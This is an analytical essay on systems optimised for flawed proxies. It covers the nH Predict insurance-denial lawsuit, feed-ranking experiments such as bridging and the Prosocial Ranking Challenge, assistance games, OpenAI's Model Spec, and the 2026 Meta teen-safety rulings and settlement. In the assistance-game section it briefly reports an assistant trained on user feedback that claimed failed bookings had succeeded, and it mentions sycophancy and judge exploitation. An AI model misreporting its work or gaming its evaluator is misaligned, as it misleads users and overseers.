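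Even if the company's account is accurate, the tool could influence denials because it helps determine when someone asks whether coverage should end. Potter writes that internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average. If staff worked to such a target, the tool could largely determine when patients lost coverage, even if a doctor signed every denial.

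A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict in 2019, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. But at the same time, UnitedHealth handed the reviews to naviHealth, a contractor it later bought, so the increase could have come from the contractor's other practices.

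Insurers' denial rates are also hard to compare because some insurers receive more requests per member than others. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), from a physicians' association, notes that UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate in 2024 for treatments needing approval, at 12.8%, against 4.2% for Elevance Health. But UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

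In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. It kept two contract claims, which depend on UnitedHealth's written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before suing, which none of the plaintiffs had done. The court waived the requirement, reasoning that the company's alleged conduct would make it virtually impossible to meet. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of internal documents, some dating back to 2017.

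The court has yet to decide whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone who lost coverage because of nH Predict. If they can, the company may have to pay for denials that nobody appealed. If not, the case covers only the eight named plaintiffs. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent the whole group. She expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began. The delay is hard on the plaintiffs because they are old. In July, they asked the court to replace William Hull with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026). He was the third plaintiff since February 2025 whose estate had taken over the claim.

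### Making it easier to object

These operators could ignore the people they harmed more easily than can a social media company funded by advertising, whose users can leave. Parents cannot choose another tax authority, and a patient in a nursing facility can hardly change insurers during her recovery, so she has to object through a formal procedure while she is ill.

Giving people reasons for decisions would help them challenge errors. The Dutch parents could not correct their applications because nobody would tell them what was wrong. A Medicare patient whose nursing coverage is ending receives a notice, but only those who appeal get the detailed explanation, as UnitedHealth Group mentions in a footnote. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before they know the full grounds for the decision.

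A right to an explanation is of little use if it applies only to fully automated decisions. In the childcare case a civil servant reviewed the high-scoring applications, and UnitedHealth says that a doctor makes every denial. Amnesty International recommends that governments explain decisions however much a human was involved. The explanation also has to be useful to the person who receives it. A parent needs to know that a signature is missing more than how a model combined dozens of risk factors.

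California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High* reports that, since January 2026, a federal rule has required insurers to give specific reasons when they deny a request for approval, and to publish their rates of denial, appeal and reversal. The first published figures cover 2025, before the rule took effect, so they can't show the effect of giving reasons. The share of denials that patients appeal had already risen, from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If the success rate of appeals stayed constant, insurers would still keep 91% of the money they initially saved through wrong denials, down from 94%.

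Publishing reversal rates puts some pressure on insurers, but they can respond either by making fewer wrong denials or by conceding fewer appeals. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the decisions that patients appealed in 2025. The published totals do not show which services the insurers had refused, so outsiders cannot easily tell which response caused a change in the rate.

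Shifting the burden of proof would change the incentive more directly. If an operator had to keep paying until it showed that a claim was invalid, it would lose money by delaying and could not save money by citing an unexplained suspicion. Under that rule, the Dutch authority would have had to name the missing document before stopping a family's payments. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota recalled an earlier case in which it had found no irreparable harm because the patients' benefits continued during their appeals. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case, by contrast, had to pay for their own care or go without.

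Under this protection, operators would pay some invalid claims and not recover all of the money. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control spending, which requires someone to deny unnecessary care.

Regulators could also check a random sample of decisions for errors instead of relying on appeals. Suppose independent doctors re-examined 100 of an insurer's 1,000 denials, chosen at random, and found 40 of them wrong. If the insurer then had to pay for an estimated 400 wrong denials, it would no longer gain from those that nobody appealed. Rotterdam's random checks show that an agency can collect this kind of evidence. Patients would still need a quick way to appeal, because a later payment would not give them the care they had missed.

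## Training and ranking systems on better objectives

Sampling an insurer's decisions for errors would make wrong denials less profitable. Engineers can also change a system's objective, as researchers did when they trained a hospital's risk score on illness instead of spending, and as test designers do when they deduct points for wrong answers. Feeds and chat assistants have no ready replacement objective, because nobody records whether an evening of scrolling was worthwhile or whether advice worked out. For these systems, engineers have tried adding signals other than engagement, waiting longer before judging a change, and building assistants that treat the user's goal as uncertain.

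### Asking users about single posts

Much of what platforms have learned about feeds is private. The fullest public record is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the workshop of platform staff and academics that Milli and colleagues cited. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more reliably than a chronological feed does, and they thought that adding other signals could improve retention further.

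One such signal is the *item survey*, a question about a single post, like "Is this post worth your time?" The platform asks a small random sample of users and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It then adds a term, w × P("worth my time"), to its ranking formula, alongside the terms for likes and comments.

Surveying a random sample of users helps because a small group of heavy users often accounts for most of the clicks and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

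The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Posts with predicted answers one standard deviation above average would therefore have actual answers only about 0.2 standard deviations above average. Even so, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

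Survey results also depend on the wording. People nearly always give 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube used a scale that ran from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion. A company could just as easily look for the question that would reduce engagement least when its answers are used for ranking.

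Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-run retention, though other survey models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this, so outsiders have to rely on the platforms' own reports.

### Waiting longer for the result

A *quality signal* is a score for a post that doesn't depend on who is viewing it. It might mark the post as clickbait, spam or useful professional advice. Public evidence suggests that using some quality signals raises retention, but a company has to wait long enough to see the gain.

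| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time recovered after three months and rose above the comparison group's |
| Facebook removed several quality signals for a random group of users | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. With tests that short, YouTube would probably have rejected a change that later proved beneficial, and Facebook might have concluded that its clickbait filter was a waste of money. If a change lowers a platform's viewing time by 0.5% for three months and then raises it to 0.5% above the original level, the gain makes up for the loss after six months, but a team that decides after two weeks sees only the loss.

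Companies can avoid this mistake by keeping some users on the old ranking for six months or a year and comparing them with everyone else. Many already do this to judge a team's work, but it is too slow and expensive for testing every possible set of weights. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for finding the best weights for retention.

A longer test still measures retention, so it will detect a feed that people eventually abandon in disgust, but not flattery that users mistake for good advice or an app that students keep using only because their classmates do.

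### Controls that few people use

Platforms could let users say what they want to see. Most have controls for blocking an account, muting a word or seeing less of something, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any control other than the follow button. Researchers estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% of Twitter's users had opted out of its ranked feed.

Low use of an optional setting does not prove that people are content with the default. Meta found that 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left it on when it was on from the start. The operator chooses the default, which made a nearly fiftyfold difference in use here.

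The few people who complain provide useful information. On Facebook, negative feedback was about 0.5% as common as positive reactions. In a 2022 analysis, a ranking that used this feedback to predict what people would dislike raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Some users abuse the controls, for instance by reporting posts they merely disagree with, so platforms limit how much any one person's complaints count.

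### Rewarding approval from both sides

*Bridging* means ranking content higher when it is constructive or when people from opposed groups value it. Suppose Republicans and Democrats would rate two posts as follows, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Post | Republicans | Democrats | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Democratic senator | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Report on a new flood defence | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

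Ranking by the total puts the attack first, while ranking by the lower score puts the flood defence first. X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts and favours notes found helpful by people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments appealing to a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those appealing to one side.

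University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read short feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers assigned each participant one of five methods for choosing the posts. One method, bridging, brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. A personalised engagement ranking left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet participants rated its posts as more insightful. A platform that chose its ranking by asking users which posts were insightful would therefore have kept the one with the worst results for accuracy and polarisation.

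### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and related ideas on people's own Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three rankings through a competition and added two of their own. Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the classifiers for those two, helped fund the work.

The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to the researchers' server. The server rearranged, replaced or added posts, but left the adverts in place. Each participant saw one of the five new rankings or, in the control group, the platform's usual one.

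| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of liberals and conservatives | Not significant |
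| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

The polarisation measure combined how warmly people felt towards each party's supporters with how comfortable they were having them as friends. Across all five rankings it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 49th percentile. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own side and the other side narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate the change to undoing two and a half years of polarisation.

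People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. Most of the decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team had too little time to test the rankings on users, or that news about the other party is depressing. Add News may therefore have benefited the public slightly while making its users' experiences worse. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by about as much as Add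 News without a significant decline in experiences, which makes it the more promising of the two.

### How far to trust the effect

An effect this small could be due to chance. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and if none of them had changed, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five rankings showed less polarisation, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the researchers compared all five with the same control group.

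*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate, more reassuring experiment on 1,256 users of X, which ran for ten days during the same election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and a browser extension moved them down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a week of seeing fewer such posts made people 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and a week of seeing more made them 2.48 points cooler. People who saw fewer of these posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but not when asked the day after the experiment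 ended.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2.11 points measure warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 points measure the gap in warmth towards the two parties. Still, two experiments with different methods found small effects in the same direction. The experiments with Meta in 2020 found no such effect, perhaps because they changed the order of posts or whose posts people saw, but did not select for constructive content.

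Both teams could change only what people saw on a computer. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on desktop, but most people mainly use their phones. The same ranking on every device might have had a larger effect. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, so they probably did not distort the comparison, but those who stayed may not be typical users.

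Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. But they would also have a reason to write posts that the classifier mistakes for constructive ones. The team had to drop one classifier, meant to detect nuance, because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had rewarded high scores from that classifier, people would soon have learned to write longer comments. Creators had no reason to game the experiment's rankings because only a few thousand people saw them, so the experiment can't show whether creators would respond more by writing constructively or by gaming the classifier.

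### The price for the platform

Under the healthier rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They conclude that such rankings need not conflict with a business built on engagement, but Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms.

For the hypothetical platform with 100 million users, one advert a minute and one cent per advert, losing 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) per user per day would cost $370,000 a day, or about $135 million a year. Gaining 0.32 minutes would earn about $117 million a year. The extension changed only desktop feeds, so a change on every device could cost or earn more.

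Nobody knows why X was different. Stafford speculates that its ranking had shown people so much infuriating material that the new feeds came as a relief. Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent on X, so the pattern did not hold for every ranking even there. Piccardi and colleagues' preprint found no significant change in time on X or in likes, but The Decoder reports that people with the cleaner feeds spent somewhat less time there and liked fewer posts.

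If the gain on X is real, X's ranking was worse than it needed to be for both the company and the public. X would then have a commercial reason to change it, much as YouTube had a reason to demote tabloid videos, while Facebook would have to give something up to change its own ranking.

Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, choose or create feeds of this kind. It does not need a large platform's consent, but it depends on people choosing a feed, which few did when Twitter offered a choice.

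### Assistants that are unsure what the user wants

Training a chat assistant on human ratings rewards it for looking helpful, whether or not it is. It also gives the assistant little reason to ask what the user meant, because people rate one answer at a time. Training with an *assistance game* removes both problems, at least in theory. The game treats the person and the assistant as two players who share a score, which depends on whether the person's goal is met. Only the person knows the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person says and does.

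Suppose a user asks for "the usual flight", and the assistant assigns a 70% probability to the early one. Booking the right flight earns 10 points, booking the wrong one loses 10, and interrupting the user with a question loses 1.

- Booking at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average.
- Asking first: 10 − 1 = 9 points.

In an assistance game, the assistant does better to ask unless it is more than 95% sure. It also gains nothing by lying, because its score depends on whether the user has a flight. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, an assistant trained on user feedback learned to report that failed bookings had succeeded.

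Until recently, researchers could solve such games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a player construct a house in the video game Minecraft, even though the assistant can't see the plan. The number of possible plans is about 1 followed by 400 zeros. Their method trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the player's next moves, then searches for the actions likely to help most.

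The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated player based partly on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The simulated player needed an average of 245 building actions when working alone, 179 with the new assistant, and 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant used the correction to find and remove others.

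This is good evidence that the method can work on a complicated task, but scoring is easy in Minecraft because the training program has the plan and can check every block exactly. For a chat assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one language model could play a user with a secret task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. That verdict would again be a proxy, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, which would have been hard to do in Minecraft.

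Their paper only proposed using the method for chat assistants, and later work such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) is largely mathematical. There is no good evidence yet from a commercial product. The operator would still decide whose goal counts, so the same mathematics could train an assistant to infer what a shop wants its customers to buy.

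### Writing down the intended behaviour

Developers already train and test their models against behaviour specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec contains hard rules that nobody can override, such as refusing to help make a bomb, and defaults that apply unless someone changes them, such as avoiding sycophancy. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking the user to justify the idea.

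In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of tests covering as many of the document's statements as possible, and reported that newer models complied with it better than older ones. OpenAI believes most of the improvement is real, and that a small part comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. This is some evidence that specifications work. But OpenAI wrote the rules and the tests and trained the models, and it usually sets the target no more than about three months ahead of its models' current behavior. The trend also cannot show how much of the improvement came from having a written document.

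The GPT-4o episode is counterevidence. OpenAI had a Model Spec by 2024 and used it in training, but still released the sycophantic update in April 2025.

Under the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should rely more on judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the revision similar in practice to the previous version and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that current models do not yet fully reflect the revision and that OpenAI is exploring new ways to train them on its principles. It is too early to tell whether the revision has changed how models behave.

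A specification gives outsiders something to check. For example, anyone can ask ChatGPT for a tobacco business plan and compare the response with the specification. OpenAI's promise not to optimise answers for revenue is much harder to check, because it concerns the company's intentions in training, which users cannot see.

### When the better objective costs more

Whether an operator adopts a better objective depends largely on how much it would lose by doing so. Demoting tabloid videos eventually increased viewing on YouTube, so the company had to wait for a benefit more than it had to put the public's interests first. Operators sometimes do more than self-interest requires. In 2021, after years of criticism and internal warnings, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. But in 2020, to avoid losing visits, it had chosen the weaker demotion of posts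 that users called bad for the world.

Better technology, such as a survey model that predicts answers more accurately or a bridging ranking that people enjoy more, can reduce what an operator gives up by switching to a better objective. Outside researchers can help by showing that an alternative works and estimating what the operator would lose by adopting it, but they cannot make Facebook accept 22 fewer seconds a day from each user. Jason Burton, the Copenhagen experiment's lead researcher, and his colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary because platforms may hesitate to adopt a ranking that threatens their business.

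## Making companies pay through courts and regulation

*Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can make a harmful objective too expensive to keep, but it works poorly when each injured person has to sue alone. Suppose an app does $10,000 of harm to each of 100,000 teenagers, $1 billion in all, and 1% of them sue and win full compensation. The company pays $10 million, and the other families bear the remaining $990 million. Courts would have to award each winner 100 times their loss to make the company pay for all the harm.

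The law has ways around this. A state can sue on behalf of all its residents. A statute can set a penalty for each violation, so that nobody has to prove what each person lost. A judge can order a company to pay to repair the damage or, through an injunction, to change what it does. Meta faced all of these in the United States in 2026.

| Case | Who decided | Money | Changes to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
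| Los Angeles, March | Jury | $6 million, together with YouTube | None |
| New Mexico, March | Jury | $375 million | None |
| New Mexico, August | Judge | $567 million | Time limit, fewer notifications, less contact with adults |
| 51 attorneys general, August | Settlement entered by a judge | $12.19 billion to $17.21 billion | Time limit, overnight block, optional unpersonalised feed and others |

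### Two verdicts in two days

On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a combined $6 million against them, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes.

The outcome of the appeal matters more than the $6 million award because it could affect other cases. The privacy group EPIC notes that individuals and school districts have brought thousands of similar lawsuits. Two thousand awards of $6 million would total $12 billion. If the verdict stands, plaintiffs in those cases can expect more from a trial or a settlement, so overturning it would save the companies far more than $6 million.

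A jury in New Mexico had reached a larger verdict the day before. The state accused Meta of breaking a consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed. They found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The state did not have to show that any of those young people had become ill.

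### The New Mexico order

In the second phase of the case, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. His reasoning is in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but should not close down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and adverts as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. Schools, hospitals and the police had to deal with the results, which makes the harm an externality.

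Some of the evidence came from Meta's own files. A diagram in a 2020 presentation showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. According to an internal document from June 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, were teenagers. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could train its recommendation systems to favor safety or education, and could evaluate them over the long run instead of in very short experiments.

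Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. He limited it to five years, and reduced the amount further because other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm. He also ordered Meta to:

- cap use by under-18s at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day
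- stop most notifications to them overnight and during school hours
- hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees
- never recommend a young person's account to an adult who has no connection to it

Judge Biedscheid's order left Meta's algorithms mostly alone, granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He found the state's requests vague and compared them to putting a factory in receivership. He also thought they would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The ban on recommending young people's accounts to strangers restricts one output of the algorithms, but Meta may still rank posts by predicted engagement.

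He also ordered no changes to infinite scroll or autoplay, although he agreed that they contribute to addictive use. One reason was that every large platform has these features but only Meta was in court, so an order restricting them might have severely harmed Meta and sent its users to its rivals. Meta would then have been like the company in the earlier payoff table that restrains itself while its rival does not.

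The fund and the jury's penalty bring Meta's bill in New Mexico to $942 million, DW reported. According to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, Meta has said it will appeal, and the company has no deadline for introducing the safeguards. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### What Meta agreed with the states

Later that month Meta settled a much larger case. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that the states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed features that drive compulsive use by young people, misled families about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026. On 26 August Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered a consent judgment, which made the settlement a court order.

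Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. With narrow exceptions, nobody can use the agreement as evidence against Meta in other proceedings. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the agreement does not end other lawsuits, including those that individuals and school districts have brought on their own behalf. Those plaintiffs still have to prove their cases from the beginning.

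The main terms apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories.

| Feature | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Limit it to two hours across Facebook and Instagram together, unless a parent allows more |
| Night | Block both apps from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Silence most of them from 10 pm to 7 am and during school hours |
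| Interruptions | Show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use |
| Like counts | Hide them, unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Feed | Offer a feed of posts from accounts the user follows, in order of time |
| Autoplay | Let the user or a parent turn it off |

The two-hour limit does not count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes. PPC Land points out that this gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos. The limit is itself a proxy for compulsive use, and it counts minutes of only some activities, so Meta can meet it by moving young people to others.

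The feed and autoplay terms are weaker than the others because they only give users an option. Very few people chose to hide like counts when Meta let them, which suggests that few teenagers will choose the plain feed. But Meta must offer it within ten days of identifying a new teenage account, and again every 90 days unless the user turns the reminders off, without favouring either answer. Parents who supervise an account can require it.

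Teenagers keep the personalised feed by default, and Meta can still rank it for engagement, as before, for up to two hours a day. The settlement therefore limits how long teenagers are exposed to the system more than it changes what the system is optimised for.

It is too soon to know how well any of this works. The plain feed and the pauses are due in late December 2026, and the time limit and overnight block in late February 2027.

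### Checking compliance

An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps to the agreement. Meta and a bipartisan committee of six attorney general offices had until 26 October to choose the auditor together, and Meta pays the reasonable costs.

The auditor can demand data, internal documents and access to staff, except where legal privilege applies. It will write five annual reports, and Meta has 30 days to comment on each draft. If the auditor finds serious weaknesses, Meta has to write a plan to correct them, which the auditor must approve. The states receive the full reports and the public receives a summary.

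Biedscheid refused New Mexico a monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure or what would count as a pass. Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers consider the auditor a key but imperfect part of the wider settlement.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, is less satisfied. In Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, he says that the public will probably never see the underlying data. He wants "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to produce substantially better results than its past measures did and have someone independent measure the harm. Without such obligations, Meta could install every feature on time and pass each audit while teenagers slept as badly as before. Another weakness is that the auditor depends on Meta's approval and money.

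### Limits that depend on Snap, TikTok and YouTube

The most unusual terms take effect only if Meta's main competitors accept similar limits.

| | Meta alone | Snap, TikTok and YouTube also bound |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, two hours across both |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| How long these limits last | Five years | Ten years |
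| Further payments to the states | None | Up to $5.02 billion |

A competitor becomes bound if it signs an agreement with a state, comes under a law with equivalent rules, or adopts such rules voluntarily and has an independent auditor certify that it has done so. In each case, the competitor must also verify ages about as strictly as Meta does and undergo at least five years of audits.

The money also depends on each of these competitors with annual profits above $10 billion owing the state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments to it. A version of this test applies to groups of states. If a state never meets the conditions, Meta keeps that state's share.

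Meta (2026) wants other companies to be restricted too because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". The evidence in New Mexico makes this plausible. A 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. If a girl reaches her limit on Instagram and spends the next hour on TikTok, she goes to bed no earlier, and TikTok shows her an hour of adverts instead of Meta.

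Biedscheid dealt with this problem by ordering less. The settlement instead starts with limits that Meta will accept even if its rivals don't face them, and tightens them once those rivals can no longer profit from Meta's restraint. This removes much of Meta's reason to resist the tighter limits.

The settlement with Meta also gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue the other companies. But if a state settles with Snap, TikTok or YouTube on easier terms to collect the money, it has to ease Meta's terms to match.

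However, the settlement hardly changes the rivals' own incentives. Each gains teenagers' time for as long as it stays out, and the agreement does not penalise companies that did not sign it. They will probably join only if they fear losing a lawsuit or expect a law. The Wisconsin Department of Justice calls the settlement a "down payment" towards an industry-wide standard, which is a fair description, though the rest of the industry may not follow.

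Meta is publicly campaigning for rivals to join, even though success could cost it another $5 billion. It may value equal restrictions more than that, or it may doubt that the conditions will ever be met and want credit for asking. The tighter limits would also hurt Meta less than it might seem, because a teenager who uses both apps would still have two hours, though one who uses only Instagram would lose an hour.

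### How large the bill is

Meta describes the settlement as costing about $18 billion. The agreement's own schedules, as PPC Land adds them up, give a maximum of $17.21 billion and a guaranteed minimum of $12.19 billion over ten years. The minimum works out at

$12.19 billion ÷ 10 = $1.219 billion a year,

$1.219 billion ÷ $201 billion = 0.6% of 2025 revenue.

The total ten-year minimum is also less than Meta's $15.8 billion profit in the second quarter of 2026. Based on these figures, the payments look like a modest running cost.

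Several things make the true cost lower still. Money due in 2035 is worth less than money due now, so at an interest rate of 5%, the guaranteed payments are worth about $10.2 billion today, close to the $10 billion that Meta said it expected to record as a legal expense. The states must report at least half of the money as restitution or remediation, which companies can generally deduct from their taxable income. At the federal rate of 21%, that would save Meta about a tenth of the bill. $459 million of the minimum settles separate complaints about Facebook sharing users' data, which are unrelated to addictive design.

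Other omissions make the 0.6% too low. It excludes the advertising revenue that Meta will lose when teenagers spend less time on its apps, the cost of checking ages, the $942 million in New Mexico, and any payments from the remaining lawsuits. The conditional $5 billion would raise the yearly figure to nearly 0.9%.

Revenue is also the wrong measure for judging deterrence, because Meta did not earn $201 billion from the disputed conduct. Under the rule for keeping or changing an objective, the payments should be compared with how much more Meta earned by holding teenagers' attention in the participating states than it would have earned with a safer design. Payments of $1.2 billion a year would far exceed a gain of $500 million a year, but if the gain was $3 billion a year, Meta would still have profited. The public figures are not enough to determine which amount is closer. The comparison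 should also cover all the years in which Meta made the gain, not just the ten in which it pays.

The states that settled might have won more in court. New Mexico was awarded $942 million, or roughly $450 for each of its 2.1 million residents. The settlement guarantees New Jersey about $526 million, or $55 for each of its 9.5 million residents. At New Mexico's rate, a judgment for the whole country would have come to about $150 billion, which no company would ignore. But New Mexico's award faces an appeal, and the other states had good reason to prefer guaranteed money and early changes to a long court fight.

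Meta also owes the same guaranteed instalments whether its feeds improve or get worse, so the payments serve mainly as a warning to Meta and other companies about future cases. The injunction does more to change Meta's future conduct, because the states can go back to court if Meta breaks it.

### Addictive design in European law

The European Union can tie the penalty more closely to future conduct. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can enforce this requirement without waiting for an injured person to sue.

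On 10 July 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram break the Act through addictive design, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. In April it had also preliminarily found that Meta failed to keep children under 13 off the two services.

Preliminary findings are the Commission's case against a company and do not establish a breach. Meta can examine the evidence and reply. The Commission can then drop the matter, accept binding promises, or issue a final decision with a fine. Both sets of findings were still preliminary at the end of August, when the American settlement took effect.

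The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, though actual fines can be far lower. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion on 2025 revenue, as much as the American settlement guarantees over ten years. If a company disobeys a final decision, the Commission can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For Meta, that would be up to about $27 million a day until it made the required change.

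The European case could also require bigger changes to the product. Biedscheid declined to order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendations. The American settlement leaves infinite scroll as it is and makes autoplay and recommendations optional. If the Commission confirms its findings, Meta may have to change the standard version of all three.

### Free speech

American courts are cautious about regulating ranking because choosing what to show people resembles editing. A newspaper has a constitutional right to decide what goes on its front page, and Meta argues that it deserves similar protection. Biedscheid regulated only features that do not present content, such as notifications and like counts, and not those that do, such as recommendations and autoplay.

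Other judges have been more willing to treat design as conduct. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta. On 5 August, the day before the New Mexico order, a federal judge in a case over a California law ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech.

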